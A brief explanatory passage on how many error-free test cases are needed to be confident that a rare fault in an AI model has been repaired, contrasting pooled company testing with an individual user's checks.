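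It takes many tests to confirm that a rare fault has been repaired. If a repaired assistant gets 50 cases right in a row, it could still be failing in as many as 6 per cent of cases. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one case in 200, a tester needs about 600 cases without a failure. A company can collect that many in a day by pooling cases from its users, though a fault that affects only a few of them might not show up in the pooled figure. A user who gets ten newsletters a week would need more than a year to check her own assistant.
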